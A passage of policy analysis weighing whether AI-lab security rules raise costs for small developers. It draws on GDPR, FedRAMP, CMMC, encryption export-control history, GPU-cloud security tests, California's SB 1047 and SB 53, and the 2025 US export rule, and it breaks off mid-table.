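The most alarming figures come from mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because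 of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a critique from Oxford, argues that the figure for departures is probably too high. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and the total in Apple's store did not drop in the same way. This objection is convincing for departures but weaker for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals had halved on Apple's store too. That finding is not conclusive, since a general slowdown in the app business would produce much the same pattern. Their figures also count apps, not firms, so they don't show how large the companies that gave up were.

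INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises work by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six, and the data stop less than a year after enforcement of GDPR began.

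The comparison may exaggerate the loss, because an investor who moved a deal from Berlin to Boston would lower the European count and raise the American one. The European founder would still lose the investment. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a later paper by Jia, Jin and colleagues, offers some evidence of such shifts. It found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with newer ventures, and turned to ventures closer to home.

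The GDPR's effects moderately support the cost claim. Young firms found it harder to raise money and fewer new products appeared, but the biggest vendors' gain was partly temporary.

### Selling to the US government

A cloud company needs approval under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to sell to federal agencies. In *Cloud Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported estimates of the cost of approval from eight of 13 providers. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, and one small business put its cost at $3 million.

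That figure included staff, contractors, outside assessors and changes to the company's systems, while another provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor. The sample is too small and too inconsistent to show that small firms pay more, but it suggests that their costs can still be high. All three small businesses in the sample said adapting their service to federal requirements was expensive and slow.

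Delay may have done more damage than the fees. Most applicants needed a federal agency to sponsor them, and four providers, two of them small, told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. Agencies wanted the services but did not want the work of sponsoring them. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that even a newcomer with a sponsor could expect the process to take two to three years, and that little more than 350 services had completed it in 13 years. A start-up can easily run out of money in two or three years. The sponsor rule favoured companies that already had contacts in government, and it did little in itself to make a product secure.

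The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set up a newer scheme to verify that defence contractors have the security measures their contracts require. At Level 2, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, many contractors need an outside assessment every three years. According to DefenseScoop, the department put the cost at nearly $105,000 for a small firm and about $118,000 for a larger one.

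The small firm therefore pays almost 90% of what the larger one pays. Spread over three years, the cost is about 1.7% of revenue for a contractor with sales of $2 million a year and 0.02% for one with sales of $200 million. At the lowest level, where firms assess themselves every year, the department expected small firms to pay more even in dollars, presumably because they have to hire outside help.
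Its estimates were $5,977 for a small firm and $4,042 for a larger one, according to official figures reproduced by Lazarus Alliance, a compliance company. In the same figures, 74% of the firms covered are small.

The Defense Department concluded that its CMMC rule would have a significant economic impact on many small firms, and GAO reports that the department estimated the total cost at about $4 billion a year. CMMC mainly adds the cost of proving compliance, so the department's estimates leave out most of the cost of the security measures themselves, which contractors were already required to have.

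The Defense Department is phasing in its CMMC requirement over three years, partly to limit the expense for small firms (Friedman, 2025, *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*). BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives estimates of 1,104 small firms affected in the first year and about 230,000 by the fourth. But JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here* noted in 2025 that several large contractors were already demanding compliance from their subcontractors. An exemption for small AI developers could similarly help less than it seems to, if their biggest customers insist on the standard anyway.

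All the CMMC figures are forecasts. They show that the burden is uneven, but they don't show how many suppliers will leave the defence business because of it.

### Encryption and free software

For most of the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption because its intelligence and police agencies feared losing the ability to read other people's messages. Until 1996 it classed the software as a munition. Companies could readily export only weak encryption, so Netscape offered Americans a browser with strong encryption and everybody else a version with weak encryption. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to break a message protected by the weak version in eight days.

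A company could pay lawyers to apply for export licences and engineers to maintain a second version, but a volunteer who gave source code away on the internet had no practical way to control who downloaded it. Phil Zimmermann, who released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, was under criminal investigation for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case. Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, kept its encryption software on servers outside the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of publicly available source code, in most cases requiring only that the publisher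 notify it.

US export controls on encryption are the best precedent for the complaint that security rules fall hardest on open developers. They offer little support for the complaint that such rules protect incumbents, because Microsoft, Netscape and other large companies were losing foreign sales and also fought the controls. The government wanted the controls for its own reasons, and no leading firm planned the harm to open developers.

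The encryption controls differed from lab security in two important ways. They kept little from a determined adversary because strong encryption was already available abroad, while a lab's unreleased model may have no equivalent elsewhere. They also restricted publication itself, which a duty to guard unreleased weights does not do.

### A $100 million programme at two labs

A hypothetical example shows how much a rule's effect depends on its design. A security programme that cost any lab $100 million a year would take 1% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year and 20% for one that spends $500 million. The table changes one thing at a time, and the large lab pays $100 million in every case.

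| Design of the rule | Cost to the small lab | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab runs the full programme | $100 million | 20% |
| The rule covers only labs that spend over $1 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| Duties depend on risk, and the small lab's models need only a $10 million programme | $10 million | 2% |
| Five small labs split a $100 million facility and each spend $5 million of their own | $25 million | 5% |
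| The same facility, with public money paying half | $15 million | 3% |

The coverage threshold helps the small lab most, but it leaves the lab's weights unprotected. Also, a lab whose budget grows past $1 billion owes $100 million all at once, a tenth of its budget, and may prefer to stay just below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company.

Scaling duties to risk avoids both problems if the small lab's models are less dangerous. If they are just as dangerous, a thief gains as much from stealing either lab's models, and the small lab again pays 20%. A shared facility works even then, but a single break-in could expose five labs.

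The 20% case would rarely arise under a rule whose threshold moves with the frontier, because a lab that spends $500 million a year in total can't afford a billion-dollar training run. But training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so a rule with a fixed capability threshold will cover smaller labs each year. The people who write such rules should plan for this.

### Who could share the cost

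People who want stricter security have several answers to the cost claim. The most direct is public funding, because they see protection against foreign intelligence services as part of national defence. In the example, bringing the small lab down to the large lab's 1% would cost $95 million a year, or close to $1 billion for ten such labs. The US government could afford this, but it is a lot to give to private companies, and legislators would want something in return.

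The government could instead run secure computing centres and let small developers use them. The National AI Research Resource is a modest start. This pilot programme has given American researchers access to computing since 2024 and includes a secure branch for sensitive data. A centre for commercial developers would have to be far larger, and somebody would have to decide who gets in. That decision could easily become a barrier itself, as it did with FedRAMP's sponsors. The government might also object to developers of open models publishing weights trained on its machines, so the contract should settle that question before training starts.

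Free threat intelligence is the cheapest remedy, because sending a warning to a hundred labs costs little more than sending it to ten. The National Security Agency already offers defence contractors free threat information and a service that blocks connections to known malicious sites. A small lab still needs someone on duty who can act on the warnings.

With shared designs, labs would not each have to solve the same engineering problems. The SL5 Task Force, a group working out how labs could reach RAND's top security level, drafts such designs. Shared designs can reduce the cost of planning a secure data centre, but not the cost of guarding and staffing it. A design that assumes the lab owns its buildings will also do little for a lab that rents, so it would help if some small developers took part in the drafting.

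Faster approval is the remedy with the most evidence behind it. FedRAMP cut its final review to under 30 days by September 2025, largely by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports the government's estimate that authorisation takes about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year. A new route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with evidence that computers can check, and it no longer requires a sponsor. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* credits that change with admitting kinds of service that had previously struggled to get in, above all compliance software.

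FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the new route to all providers and set June 2027 as the deadline for new applications under the old one. In August 2026 the programme also opened a temporary route for companies that had lost their sponsor, as FedRAMP (2026) had announced. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by November the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to complete the full new process at the middle level.

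Perplexity is new to government work but is not a small business, and the faster times cover only the government's review, not the months a company spends preparing for it. But much of the old barrier was the wait for review, which FedRAMP shortened while still requiring providers to show that their services are secure. Designers of an approval process for AI labs could do the same from the start.

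### Security tests of small GPU clouds

Many AI developers rent the graphics processors (GPUs) that run their AI from specialist companies called "neoclouds". From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters of machines from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers could see information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. The flaws they used were already public, some for more than three years.

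At one provider, each customer had a dashboard that showed only its own activity, but the key the dashboard used could read every customer's records. Another provider ran software more than two years out of date and let customers share machines. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that let one customer run code on another's system, and they demonstrated it between two accounts of their own. One of that provider's customers was a company that serves open-weight models to the public. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and might have altered the answers.

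A critic of security rules can read these results as a warning about barriers to entry. If a law allowed only certified clouds to hold valuable weights, many neoclouds would fail certification at first, and their customers would move to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A proponent can answer that these customers ought to move, or that the neoclouds ought to fix their systems.

The proponent has the stronger argument on basic security. Most of the fixes were updates or corrected settings, and SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that finds outdated software in minutes, so carelessness explains these failures better than lack of money does. Carelessness also affects large companies. Microsoft's Azure failed a check for an up-to-date driver, though it did far better overall than the weakest provider. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the subject because it sells research and rates these clouds. The article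 mostly describes individual cases, so it is hard to tell how common each flaw is.

The critic's reading is stronger where the fix is a new design. Giving each customer its own machine costs more than putting several on one machine with only a thin layer of software between them. Nanos and colleagues note that frontier labs already rent whole machines and generally give the cloud operator read-only access to their systems. A start-up that rents part of a machine lacks the bargaining power to get such terms. It has the most to lose from a badly secured cloud, and it will probably also pay more when the cloud operator improves security.

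## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California came close to making the protection of model weights a legal duty. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, that February. Both houses passed it in August, the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Both bills put their main duties on the richest developers, so they show how well a coverage threshold answers the complaint about costs.

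### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to have reasonable technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification before it began training a "covered model". These protections had to suit the model's risks, including attack by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups such as state hackers. Also before training, the developer needed the ability to shut the model down promptly and a written safety and security protocol, which set out how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, but could redact trade secrets and sensitive details.

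Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. If somebody stole the weights and the theft raised the risk of a critical harm, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general.

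SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) had the same duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

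Andrew Weber, a former US defence official, backed the bill because of its security duty. In The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*, he argued that everyone would be at risk if an adversary stole a powerful system. But the bill did not prescribe any of RAND's security levels, and stopping the best state hackers would take SL4 or SL5. "Reasonable" protections need not stop every attack, and a court would have had to decide how much protection was enough.

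Fines were possible only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Because nobody can recall published weights, a duty to shut down every copy of a model is one that no publisher can meet.

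The April 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to imposing such a duty. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", a term the definition did not limit to the developer. The draft also required developers to prevent unsafe modifications of the model, which anyone with a downloaded copy can attempt.

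A developer could avoid these duties by certifying that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, even one that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. To be exempt from the start, it had to make this judgement before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called that a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model to test it. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June.

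The definition of a shutdown, and the rule on who answers for a fine-tuned model, changed several times.

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to be able to shut down | When responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model |
|---|---|---|
| April draft | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Never |
| Text before the June committee | Copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Above 25% of the computing used in the original training |
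| June amendments | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text, August | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had always intended the shutdown duty to apply only to models in the developer's control, and that he believed the bill had never required more for derivatives. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) likewise said that versions before June had unambiguously limited the duty to models the developer controlled, but the April wording does not support this.

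Brookings accepted that the June wording was ambiguous, because it attached the phrase about control only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) had pointed out the same gap in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, and the legislature closed it that month. The critics were therefore right about the text for most of the bill's life, and their objection improved it.

The rule on fine-tuning was harder to fix. The Assembly committee noted in June that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications, or 65 million times as many. Under the June threshold, the original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tuning, from a trivial adjustment to a training run nearly a third the size of the original. The committee was not sure that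 anyone could guarantee a model's safety across that range.

The $10 million threshold added in August helped people who fine-tune models. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations. The threshold did not solve the original developer's problem.

### What publishers still risked

Under the final text, a developer still had to take reasonable care that altered versions of its model, including those outside its control, did not cause critical harm. It also had to test for dangers that modification might bring out. The definition of altered versions is muddled. Read literally, it includes lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which was almost certainly not intended.

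Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless when its safeguards were so easy to remove. A closed developer with an equally dangerous model could point to its filters and its power to block accounts. An open developer would therefore have found the same legal standard harder to meet, even without the shutdown problem.

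The bill softened this with something close to a test of marginal risk. Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. An open developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that a covered closed model already gave out the same dangerous information, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would take that into account.

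Wiener and Brookings replied that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability is limited because contracts between software companies and their users often bar claims for purely economic loss. That answer is weak for the harms in this bill, because the victims of a biological weapon would not have signed a contract with the developer and their losses would not be purely economic. A stronger objection is that the bill makes lawsuits more likely, even if the duty is old, because it names the harms, requires tests for them and lets the attorney general sue.

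The critics worried most about how large companies would respond. Rob Sherman of Meta, whose letter the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, wrote that the bill would jeopardise open models that start-ups and small businesses rely on. A researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, when signing *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories, argued that small developers build on models trained by large organisations, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to publish them.

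A coverage threshold does not protect a small firm that depends on a larger company's open models. A start-up building on Meta's models would have had no obligations under SB 1047, but it would still have lost its source of new models if Meta had stopped publishing them. The likelihood of that depended on how dangerous the next models turned out to be, because the bill prohibited only releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. For an ordinary model, the bill would have added the cost of testing, paperwork and an audit, which Meta could easily afford.

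Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI and that coders would have to "predict every possible use" of their models. The August amendment addressed her first objection. Her second overstated the duty, which was to take reasonable care against a short list of disasters. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, objected to the whole approach and wanted the law to regulate harmful applications instead of the technology. No amendment could have satisfied him. Regulating applications would also do little about theft, since a foreign intelligence service that steals a model will not obey rules on how to use it.

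### Small developers and the $100 million line

More than 140 AI start-up founders signed a letter against SB 1047 that the accelerator Y Combinator organised in June 2024, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The letter claimed, among other things, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying to the government, not making an honest mistake, and that the bill did not apply to start-ups. The final version dropped the criminal penalty.

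Andreessen Horowitz, which manages over $35 billion and had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, made a more detailed case that start-ups would have to comply. It argued that the bill would concentrate the market in favor of big technology companies, because they have large legal teams while start-ups would have to pay outside counsel. This is the standard form of the cost claim, and it depends on start-ups having to comply.

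On that point the firm's evidence was poor. It said that early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its support was that many had raised that much from investors, while the threshold concerned the computing cost of a single model. It also said that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the firm was counting the models' entire training. It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, although the bill placed these duties on "developers" and defined the word to exclude people who make small changes.

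It had a fair point about fine-tuning costs. The version it criticised set the fine-tuning threshold as a quantity of computing, with no dollar figure, so smaller firms would have crossed it as computing became cheaper. The $10 million minimum met that objection too.

The dollar amounts were the most important protection for small developers. The April draft had none. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024, so falling costs would have brought in smaller companies every year. The $100 million minimum reversed that trend, because once training with 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer could do it with no duties under the bill.

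This makes the threshold a good reply to the cost claim but a worse safety measure. From 2027, the state agency could change the computing figures but not the dollar amounts. The Assembly committee wrote that the legislature might have to act if such models became cheap and proved dangerous. In his veto message, Newsom raised a similar concern, which was almost the opposite of the start-ups' complaint. He thought that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

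The cost claim largely fails for small developers, but a company just above the line could still have struggled. The bill made it possible, though not required, for courts to expect SL4 security. If they had, the security team alone would have cost roughly $40 million a year, equal to 40% of the computing bill for a $100 million model and 4% for a $1 billion model.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

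Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that trade groups for the industry's largest companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, months before start-ups became vocal. This is evidence against the charge that the bill was a device for protecting incumbents, since they would be expected to support such a bill. Some signatories of the veto letter nevertheless believed the charge. The chief executive of Nous Research, a small developer of open models, called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies.

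OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in August, arguing that national security is a federal responsibility and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Wiener's own party, also objected. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found substantial problems.

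Anthropic (2024) first offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it, and got many but not all of the changes it wanted. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with the leading labs, also publicly supported the bill in late August.

| Who | Position | Main reason given | Would the bill have applied to them? |
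|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules | Yes, for its next large models |
| Google | Raised concerns | Set out in a letter to Wiener | Yes |
| Meta | Raised concerns | Harm to open models, missing standards | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Honest, enforceable safety protocols | Yes |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | In favour | Risk to the public | Probably |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Costs to start-ups, harm to open models | No, but perhaps to companies it funds |
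| Y Combinator and over 140 founders | Opposed | Liability, loss of talent | Few if any |
| California and U.S. Chambers of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Burden on industry | Some members |
| Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Ion Stoica | Opposed | Harm to open research and innovation | Not as academics |
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | In favour | Catastrophic risk | No |
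| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Catastrophic risk, public oversight | No |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to reconcile with the capture argument. It sold closed models, had money for lawyers and auditors, and competed with Meta, which was giving models away. A law that made publishing models riskier while costing OpenAI relatively little should have suited it. Even Andreessen Horowitz, in the letter where it predicted that the bill would benefit big technology companies, wrote that the bill had met pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor".

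A sceptic could answer that OpenAI preferred a federal law because it expected to have more influence over it. OpenAI did say in its letter that the balance between open and closed models was best left to federal authorities. This is a reason to watch what OpenAI asks for in Washington, but it does not mean that OpenAI was behind SB 1047.

Anthropic fits the charge better. It said the compliance burden was feasible "for companies like ours", and praised the bill for making every covered company adopt a protocol like those that it, Google and OpenAI already had. The bill also required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of other companies developing similarly powerful models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in the veto letter that copying everyone else would become the safest way to avoid liability. The standards claim therefore has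 some support here, though the comparison was only one of several considerations and developers could choose their own methods.

Anthropic's requested changes to SB 1047 are evidence against the charge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists several, including ending penalties for violations that had caused no harm or imminent risk, dropping the proposed regulator and removing checks on large customers of cloud companies. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would not ask for these changes, because they would have lowered costs for every covered developer.

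Brookings judges that Anthropic's requested change to the attorney general's powers significantly weakened SB 1047's protection. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of outcome. If the stronger version was better for the public, companies' influence on the bill harmed the public by weakening it.

### SB 53 and disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the group's recommendations. The signed law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires companies to disclose what they do and to keep the commitments they make.

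| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Security of weights | Reasonable protections, including against state-backed attackers | Large developers publish and follow their own practices for unreleased weights |
| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours if it raises the risk of a critical harm | Report within 15 days if it results in death or injury |
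| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Dangerous releases | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Largest fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The theft rule became much weaker on its way through the legislature. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill counted any unauthorised access to the weights or copying of them as a critical safety incident. The signed law counts it only if someone dies or is injured. A foreign state that quietly copied a lab's best model would probably hurt nobody at first, so the lab would not have to report the theft under this provision. People who want stricter lab security have more reason to complain about SB 53 than small developers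 do.

The revenue threshold moved in small developers' favour, from the $100 million the committee proposed to avoid burdening start-ups to a final figure of $500 million. A developer below it that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic information when it releases the model and report serious incidents, but does not have to write a full safety framework. Revenue is easy to check and tracks a company's ability to pay, but it is a poor guide to danger. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model and be subject only to the lighter duties.

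SB 53 is also more lenient than SB 1047 about publishing weights. The framework it requires must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends when the developer publishes them. Publishing counts as a deployment and requires the same kind of report as putting a closed model on sale. These provisions don't treat an open release as a security failure, so they offer little support for the stigma claim.

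The standards claim fits SB 53 better. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to create a level playing field by turning the leading companies' voluntary commitments into law. That closely resembles the tactic the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But under SB 53 each company writes its own framework, so a competitor has to have one and follow it without having to copy Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

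An early dispute about compliance with SB 53 involved a leading lab rather than a start-up. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it has kept anyone out of the market.

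Critics have continued to make the charge. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz credited it with considering start-ups' needs, but said that regulating model development risked entrenching the biggest companies. Two weeks later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of driving a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. SB 53 is a weak example of that damage because its main duties have a $500 million threshold. The complaint is stronger where many states pass different laws, because a small company may then need lawyers just to find out which ones apply.

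## The 2025 US export rule and the EU Code of Practice, which exempt published weights

California's SB 53 makes large developers responsible for securing their weights only until they publish them. Two broader sets of rules from earlier in 2025, an American export rule in January and a European code of practice in July, also required security for secret weights and exempted published ones. People who want tighter lab security can cite these rules when critics say that guarding weights makes publishing look reckless.

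### Washington decides to watch open models

The American position goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the request and received 332 public comments. Its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

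NTIA found that open weights reduce a few large developers' control of the market and let people with less money take part in research. It assessed marginal risk so that the government would not restrict an open model more tightly than an equally risky alternative.

NTIA's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* weighs three options, although its title names only one. Restricting publication might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival states. But it would hamper outside research, including safety research, and could drive talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing, the risks would remain. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, and one pointed to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code.

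Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and write better-targeted rules. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring could be costly, especially for smaller companies. Leaving open models alone, or subsidising them, would burden developers least but would leave the government poorly informed about new dangers.

NTIA's monitoring plan uses closed models as an early warning. Officials would measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, they would have roughly that long to decide whether to restrict open models with the same ability. The plan fails if an open developer releases a model with a dangerous ability first, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model.

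### Licences for secret weights

The export rule came from another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a week before Biden left office. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also added a control on model weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to any country. The law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* that BIS considered computing power a reasonable proxy for what a model can do.

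BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 close allies. Companies based in the United States or those allies needed no licence, even to store weights elsewhere, provided that the data centre met certain security conditions and was not in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced with advanced American chips.

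The 2025 US export rule exempted published weights, however large the model. A developer could train a model with 10^27 operations and post it online for everyone, including the Chinese army, but needed a licence to send the same file privately to a bank in India. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights. The rule's security conditions for data centres also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

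Exempting published weights makes more sense as a way to protect the owner's decision about who gets the model than as a way to deny China a capability. Defenders of lab security rely on the same distinction between theft and publication.

The exemption also has less principled explanations. American export controls generally don't reach published technology, and BIS borrowed its definition of "published" from the existing regulations. No open-weight model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations, so the exemption had little immediate effect, and BIS never had to decide what to do about a published model that was both at the frontier and clearly dangerous.

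The exemption did not clearly extend to models that a developer intended to publish but was still training or testing. Their weights were still secret, so the rule, read literally, covered them. An open developer in India that wanted to rent American chips for a training run above the threshold would have faced the same obstacles as a closed one.

### How the best open model moved the threshold

The rule's threshold started at 10^26 operations but could rise as published models improved. The rule did not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching that published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to that figure, and closed models trained with fewer operations would not need a licence.

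This applies the idea of marginal risk to theft and writes it into law. It also answers part of the cost claim, because the control applied to the leading developers. If open models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months, a closed developer more than a year behind would normally have had no obligations under it. The expense fell on the leading firms rather than their weaker rivals, which is the reverse of the pattern Salop and Scheffman described.

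BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) promised to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one, but the rule itself compared models by the number of operations used to train them. That is a poor measure of power when some developers are much more efficient than others. A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a strong model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. If an inefficient American lab had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model weaker than R1, the model would have been exempt according to the announcement but probably not under the rule's wording, since matching R1 evidently took much less computing than the lab had used. The lab could have asked BIS to classify its model, but a small company might well have wanted a clearer answer before spending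 money on training.

### Data centres abroad

The security conditions were much more specific than anything in California's bills. Accredited assessors had to certify each year that the data centre met the FedRAMP High standard, the strictest tier of the US government's cloud programme. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or alarms with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet staff and run an insider-threat programme.

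Controlled weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The operator also had to cap each connection to the weights at the amount of data it needed to carry. If a thief could still extract the weights through that connection in six months or less, only a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface could use it. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second. A chatbot sends that much when some 300 people are receiving answers at once, assuming 50 tokens a second for each person and four bytes a token. Any successful commercial service would therefore have needed the reviewed interface.

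Alongside these conditions, BIS offered two kinds of approved status to companies that wanted to build data centres outside the favoured group.

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
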